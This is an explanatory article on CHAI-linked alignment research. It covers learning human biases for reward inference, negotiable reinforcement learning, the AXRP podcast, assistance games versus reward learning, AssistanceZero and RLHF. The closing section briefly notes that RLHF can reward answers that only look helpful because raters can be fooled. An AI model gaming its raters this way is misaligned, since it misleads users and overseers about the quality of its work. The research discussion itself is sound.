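A machine that infers what people want from what they do needs a human model, an assumption about how behavior depends on wants. Most methods assumed that people choose well, apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. In his interview with Filan, Shah gave the example of a person who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30 days, but takes the single chocolate on day 30. Shah and three colleagues tried to learn such biases from data in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019).

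They model a person as two parts. The reward function represents what the person wants. The "planning module" takes the reward function and a description of the surroundings and produces behavior, so it contains any biases.

Behavior alone cannot separate what a person wants from how well she chooses. Suppose someone always takes an apple and leaves the cake. She may like apples and choose well, or she may like cake and choose as badly as possible. Both explanations predict the same choices, so watching her for longer doesn't help, and a machine that acts on the wrong one will serve her the food she dislikes. When Shah's team trained a neural network to find any planner and reward function that together reproduced the behavior, the reward function it found was close to arbitrary. A machine that maximized it earned about zero true reward on average, the same as a random goal would have earned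 in those tests.

They therefore added assumptions. The first was that a person uses the same planning module in similar situations. Shah admitted that he couldn't state this formally, because a planner with a special rule for each situation is technically still one planner. In practice the team used one neural network for all the situations and relied on the tendency of such networks to find simple rules. This assumption doesn't settle the case of the apple, since the perfectly bad chooser is just as consistent as the good one. The team tried two ways of settling it:

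- **The person is close to optimal.** They first trained the planning network to copy perfect behavior in simulated environments, and then adjusted it to fit the observed behavior. Since it started near perfect planning, it was unlikely to end up at perfectly bad planning.
- **Some of the goals are known.** They gave the network the true reward function for half of the tasks, so that it could learn the biases there. They then froze the planner and used it to infer the reward functions for the other half.

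Filan objected that how strongly the first method favors near-optimal planning depends on incidental settings, such as how long the training lasts. He suggested penalizing the network directly for moving away from the optimal planner, and Shah agreed that this seemed better. Filan also suggested making the second method more realistic by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does, so an experimenter knows their relative value without knowing how much the person values money.

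Learning the planner could give better estimates of the reward function than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network was only an approximate planner, and using it instead of an exact one lost much more accuracy than learning the planner gained. The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grid worlds, with biases that the team had programmed. Real people's biases are messier, so these tests were probably easier than learning from real people.

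By the time of the interview, Shah had come to think more highly of a simple alternative, the Boltzmann model, which gives every action some probability and gives better actions more. It requires few assumptions, but it treats a repeated mistake as evidence that the person wanted the result. In its September plans, CHAI faulted the model for ignoring that people are more accurate when decisions are easy. Shah had also dropped his original reason for the project. He had believed that a superintelligent system would act as if it were maximizing some reward function, so the main task was to give it the right one.

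### Negotiable reinforcement learning

Critch's episode was about one machine with several owners, the case that ARCHES calls multi/single. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto-Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Nishant Desai, Critch and Russell asked what such a machine should do when its owners differ in what they believe as well as what they want. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another.

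If the owners share the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the machine should maximize a weighted sum of their payoffs, with fixed weights. This changes if their beliefs differ. Suppose Ana and Ben own a robot that will divide 100 sacks of grain between them tomorrow, and each wants as many sacks as possible. Ana thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and Ben thinks it is 20%.

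| Policy | What Ana expects | What Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Split the grain equally | 50 sacks | 50 sacks |
| All to Ana if it rains, all to Ben if it stays dry | 80 sacks | 80 sacks |

Both prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the weather. In general, the machine starts with a weight for each owner and multiplies it by the probability that owner had assigned to what the machine then observes. If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, Ana's weight is four times Ben's after a rainy day.

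The effect grows over many decisions. Suppose Ana gives rain a 60% chance each day and Ben gives it 40%. After ten rainy days in a row, Ana's weight is about 58 times Ben's (1.5^10). The owner who better predicts the machine's observations gains control of the machine. Both owners agreed to this in advance because each expected to gain that control.

Russell hoped that work of this kind would make it easier to share control of powerful AI and so avoid an arms race. Ana and Ben have more reason to share the robot if each expects 80 sacks instead of 50, but they can't both be right. A neighbor who thinks the chance of rain is 50% would expect each of them to get 50 sacks under either policy, and would see the bet only as added risk. An overconfident owner could agree to a deal that leaves him with almost no say. Once he starts losing, he has a reason to break the deal, and the theorem doesn't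 show how to enforce it. The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights, so two parties could accept the mathematics and still disagree about what is fair.

### AXRP up to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment, mentioned the launch in its newsletter. Filan soon invited guests from outside CHAI but also returned to the center's ideas, for example in an interview about assistance games that CHAI announced in *Two New AXRP Episodes* (2021).

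By September 7, 2026, the podcast's feed had 63 entries, according to radio.at's *AXRP*. Fifty-nine were interviews and four were announcements. The median length is an hour and 47 minutes. The busiest year was 2024, with 17 episodes, according to Play Podcasts' *AXRP*. The pace has since slowed, with only one episode released between late February and early September 2026.

Many of the interviews are about technical subjects such as interpretability, but Filan has also talked with guests about suing AI companies, AI journalism and AI-enabled coups. Some guests work on making AI more capable. In episode *48* (2026), Filan interviewed Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers. Assadi argues that AI systems should have property rights, because they would then depend on a system that also protects people. The next episode was about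 program equilibrium, which Critch and Krueger had used in ARCHES. In episode *50* (August 2026), Eli Lifland discussed *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write about a rapid rise to superhuman AI.

Listeners help pay for the podcast through the donation sites Patreon and Ko-fi. Episodes from 2024 also credited the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future. Several people have edited the podcast over the years, and Filan has had help with the transcripts since August 2022, according to his *About*.

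Filan received his doctorate in 2024 and became a senior research manager at MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. In February 2026 he was working on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By June, METR's *Daniel Filan* listed him as former staff, without naming a new employer. He still hosts the podcast.

The audience appears to be small and specialized. Castfox, a podcast directory, estimates that between 1,001 and 10,000 people listen to a new episode within about 30 days. The estimate leaves out people who only read the transcripts, including users of LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers often post. *AXRP*, the forum's page on the podcast by Multicore and DanielFilan, lists transcripts with scores as high as 72, for an interview about singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to understanding neural networks. That score suggests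 that specialists valued a long and difficult interview, but it is not evidence that any of them changed their research because of it.

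## The case for assistance over reward learning

When Shah tried to learn human biases from data, he used a common two-part design that infers a person's reward function, then acts on it in a separate step. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and nine colleagues, including Russell and Lawrence Chan, argue that a machine should do both together. Shah said on the podcast TalkRL that other researchers, including the CIRL team at CHAI, had already proposed this model, and that he wanted the paper to explain why he preferred it.

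### One policy for learning and acting

In reward learning, one module questions or watches a person and estimates her reward function, possibly as a probability distribution over many candidates. A second module takes the actions that score best on average under that estimate. An assistive machine has a single policy for both learning and acting. It treats the person as part of its environment and assumes she knows the true reward function, so it learns about her only to the extent that this helps it earn more of that reward.

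Shah's example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all of them. An assistive robot can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask her about the filling and finish the pie. A reward learner can't form this plan, because it asks questions in one module and bakes in a separate one.

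Merging the modules also cuts down on pointless questions. A household robot that must learn Alice's reward function before doing anything might ask when she likes dinner, but also what color she would paint her house and where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars, because it would learn something about her preferences from every answer. An assistive robot would ask about the aliens only if a landing looked likely. An assistive robot can also learn in the middle of a job. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl at once, whereas a reward learner would watch her make the whole pie and help the next time.

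According to Shah, reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance in which all communication happens before any action. His team also examined a compromise that people often suggested, in which the learning and acting modules take turns, perhaps for ten steps each. He thinks this fails because neither module plans around what the other will do.

### Turning the game into a POMDP

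The best policy for a robot in an assistance game depends on how the person plays. If the designer fixes a human model, only the robot's policy remains to be found. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit Shah's team with showing that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which part of the state is hidden. The conversion works as follows:

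- The state becomes a pair (s, θ). The robot can see s, for example whether the kettle is hot. It cannot see θ, the reward parameter, which encodes what the person wants.
- The person becomes part of the environment. The human model π(a | s, θ) gives the probability that someone who wants θ takes action a in state s. If the robot does r, the next state is s′ with probability Σ π(a | s, θ) · P(s′ | s, a, r), summed over the person's possible actions a.
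- The reward R(s, a, r; θ) depends on the hidden θ, so the robot has to infer which actions earn it.

The robot starts with a probability b(θ) for each possible θ. When it sees the person do a in state s, it applies Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ π(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′), summed over every possible θ′.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the person wanting tea and wanting coffee, and she takes down the teapot. If she would do that 80% of the time when she wants tea and 10% of the time when she wants coffee, the probability that she wants tea rises to 0.4/0.45, or 89%. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out, the update depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. If she took down the teapot every morning whichever drink she wanted, doing so would tell the robot nothing about her choice.

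*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) cites a classic result that the best policy in a POMDP depends only on the current belief about the hidden state. The robot can therefore plan over beliefs, and a question is an action that is likely to change them.

Merging learning and acting therefore cannot lower an ideal robot's expected reward. A learn-then-act procedure is a policy, because it chooses each action based on what the robot has seen so far. The merged planner searches every policy, including these, so the best one it finds does at least as well. This assumes that the prior and the human model are correct, that the planner finds the true optimum, and that both designs have the same actions, with the same penalties for taking them. The result applies to the average over all the people the robot might serve, so a learn-then-act robot could still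 do better for a particular person.

### An illustration: tea or coffee

The numbers in this example are invented. A user is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10, the wrong one nothing, and each step subtracts 1. The user is away for the first three steps. Boiling water takes three steps, asking takes one and brewing takes one.

| Plan | Steps | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
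| Wait, ask, boil, brew | 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| Boil, then guess and brew | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 |
| Boil while waiting, ask, brew | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The last plan scores highest because both drinks need hot water. If the user were in the room from the start, a reward learner could ask immediately and also score 5. If the robot were more than 90% sure of tea, brewing it without asking would be worth more than 5, so the merged planner would skip the question.

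The example also shows the problem with alternating between the modules. Suppose the right drink is worth only 7. Boiling and then guessing is worth 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, so an acting module that doesn't account for a later answer would not start the kettle. Waiting to ask and only then boiling is worth −1, while boiling first and then asking is still worth 2.

A programmer could fix this case by telling a reward learner to always boil water first, but would have to foresee every similar case. In the assistance framework, such behavior emerges from the solution without anyone programming it in, which Russell counts as an advantage.

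### Reward-rational choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general recipe for building a human model. They treat everything a person does as a choice from a set of options C. A "grounding function" ψ translates each option into a trajectory, meaning a full course of robot behavior. The person then chooses option c with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every option c′ in C.

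Here r is the reward function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. This is the Boltzmann model that Shah came to favor, extended from actions to any kind of feedback.

The person can press the off switch or do nothing. Pressing it translates into a trajectory in which the robot stays still from then on, and doing nothing translates into whatever the robot was about to do. Say staying still is worth 0, and carrying on is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2. With β = 1, the person presses the switch 12% of the time if carrying on is worth +2 and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. A press therefore raises the robot's probability that it was about to do harm from 50% to 88%, and the robot can use this the next time it is about to do something similar.

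Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to comparisons, demonstrations, spoken instructions and the state of a room, where shoes lined up at the door suggest that someone wanted them there. They warn that if the robot is wrong about which options the person had in mind, it will draw the wrong conclusion. The robot can use the formula to interpret feedback, but it still needs a planner to decide whether asking a question is worth delaying the tea.

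### Planning costs and wrong human models

Shah told TalkRL that the 2020 paper describes optimal agents without considering how to build them. An optimal assistant has to track the probability of every reward function Alice might have and plan for how those probabilities could change, which is intractable for large problems. A plan with ten questions, each with three possible answers, has 59,049 branches. Hadfield-Menell said in his AXRP interview that designing current systems as solutions to assistance games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the uncertainty of a truly advanced system.

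The guarantee for the merged policy also fails if the human model is wrong. One common error is to assume that people already know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies people who have to find out by trying things. At each step the person suggests one of several options, the robot picks that option or another, and the person sees how good it was. If the robot takes early suggestions as settled preferences, it may keep choosing the same option and never let the person discover a better one, so the loss can continue indefinitely.

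A reward learner also needs a model of the human, so this problem doesn't favor the older design. But because of it, the proof for ideal robots shows little about real ones, where the result depends on which design works better despite its mistakes.

### What Shah and Chan came to think

Shah did not plan to do more research on the mathematics of the paper. He said he had made his point, and he still thought AI systems should reason in an assistive way, but he had doubts about how to get such a system by scaling up deep learning. Training searches for a program that does well on the training data, and that program would have to be unsure what people want and learn from watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on those data, and many programs would do well on them, including some that don't reason about human preferences in this way. Shah would have been more excited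 about assistance games if advanced AI had looked likely to come from explicit planning and search. He finds them more useful for thinking about how a system should behave once people are using it than for deciding how to train it.

Chan was more negative when he looked back on his bandit paper in 2026. He wrote that nobody in AI safety had really built on it, mainly because assistance games never became popular. By 2022, the usual method was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train a neural network against it. This method had no person acting alongside the AI and no explicit account of what people don't know about their own preferences. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, he still calls the paper's core idea good, but he regrets using a simple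 setting and no real human data. He adds that it is far from obvious how to build people's learning into an algorithm.

Hadfield-Menell thinks many critics misunderstood the purpose of the work. In a Twitter dispute reproduced in *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement with external academic*, he described CIRL as a language for analyzing solutions to alignment and said he had never offered it as a solution. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Russell had publicly promoted it as much more than that, and that it had taken up too much of the best people's time in the field. Chan confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had been explaining his narrower view to him since about 2017. This defense addresses the charge of overclaiming, but not Chan's complaint that the theory led to few useful results.

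### AssistanceZero

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose team included Russell and Dragan, addressed the objection that assistance games are too hard to solve. Their experiment has about 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier experiments. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them a point, and each incorrect one loses them a point.

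They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The assistant had to use the same noisy score to learn both how to guess the plan and how to act on its guess. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues added two outputs to the network, one predicting the plan and the other predicting the person's next action. The search uses both to estimate what will follow from each move. This again partly separates prediction from action, but the assistant keeps revising its prediction as it builds, rather than learning first and acting later.

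They tested both methods on new houses with a simulated person trained to imitate human players.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The human model also mattered. Simulated people trained only to maximize reward built much faster than real people, and those trained only to imitate built too slowly, so the team used a mixture of imitation and search, based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. With this model, AssistanceZero saved the simulated person about 65 actions per house, compared with about four for an assistant trained to copy examples of expert help (supervised fine-tuning).

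In the human study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they worked in random order alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They rated the assistants' helpfulness out of 5:

| Assistant | Average rating (90% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

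Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed similar ones.

This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved well enough to help real people. It is weaker evidence that assistance is better than reward learning, because none of the other assistants inferred a reward function and then maximized it. The fine-tuned assistant was also pretrained on 10,000 simulated sessions but saw an expert help in only nine, while AssistanceZero could practice with a simulated partner and learn from the true score. And the participants had an exact plan in front of them, so the study didn't test Chan's problem, in which people don't yet know what they want.

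### Guarantees for learning to assist

AssistanceZero comes with no proof of how close it gets to the best possible play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first such guarantees for efficient learning, in a simpler game that repeats for T rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. Her preference can change between rounds, but not in reaction to earlier play.

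Even this game has a huge number of strategies. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5^15, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues make the problem more manageable by treating the assistant's policy as a codebook with one response for each human action. The person can choose which action to take, so for any given preference, the codebook is worth as much as its best entry. An extra entry therefore adds less to a long codebook than to a short one, and efficient approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

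The target for the players' total reward is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the players' total shortfall against this target grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The bound on the average shortfall per round thus halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the bound on the total shortfall grows only as √T, and four times as many rounds are enough to halve the bound on the average. A proof also shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

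The guarantee requires the person to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real people won't do. It also requires the assistant to see the reward after every round, whereas a household robot usually has to guess how pleased its owner is. Each round contains one action per player, so even the tea example is too long to fit in one. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions under a single fixed preference for future work.

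### How developers train today's assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues described the dominant way to train chat assistants as of 2025. Developers pretrain a model on a large amount of data, fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a variant, which rewards the kinds of answers that people rate highly. This resembles reward learning because developers first learn a reward and then use it to train the policy. But Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from how the finished system behaves, and he thinks learning from human feedback could also produce an assistive system.

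RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which discourages clarifying questions because their benefit comes only in a later turn. Chat assistants can still ask them, and a rater may prefer a question to a bad guess. Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason to expect too few questions but don't measure how often assistants ask them. RLHF can also reward answers that only look helpful, because raters can be fooled.

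Their proposed replacement is an assistance game played in chat. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it for as many turns as needed, and another model would judge at the end whether the task was done. For programming tasks, hidden tests could check the result instead. This training would reward the assistant for asking early about anything the user had left unclear. But the assistant would also adapt to the simulated user, so it could again ask too little if that user described its task more clearly than real people do.
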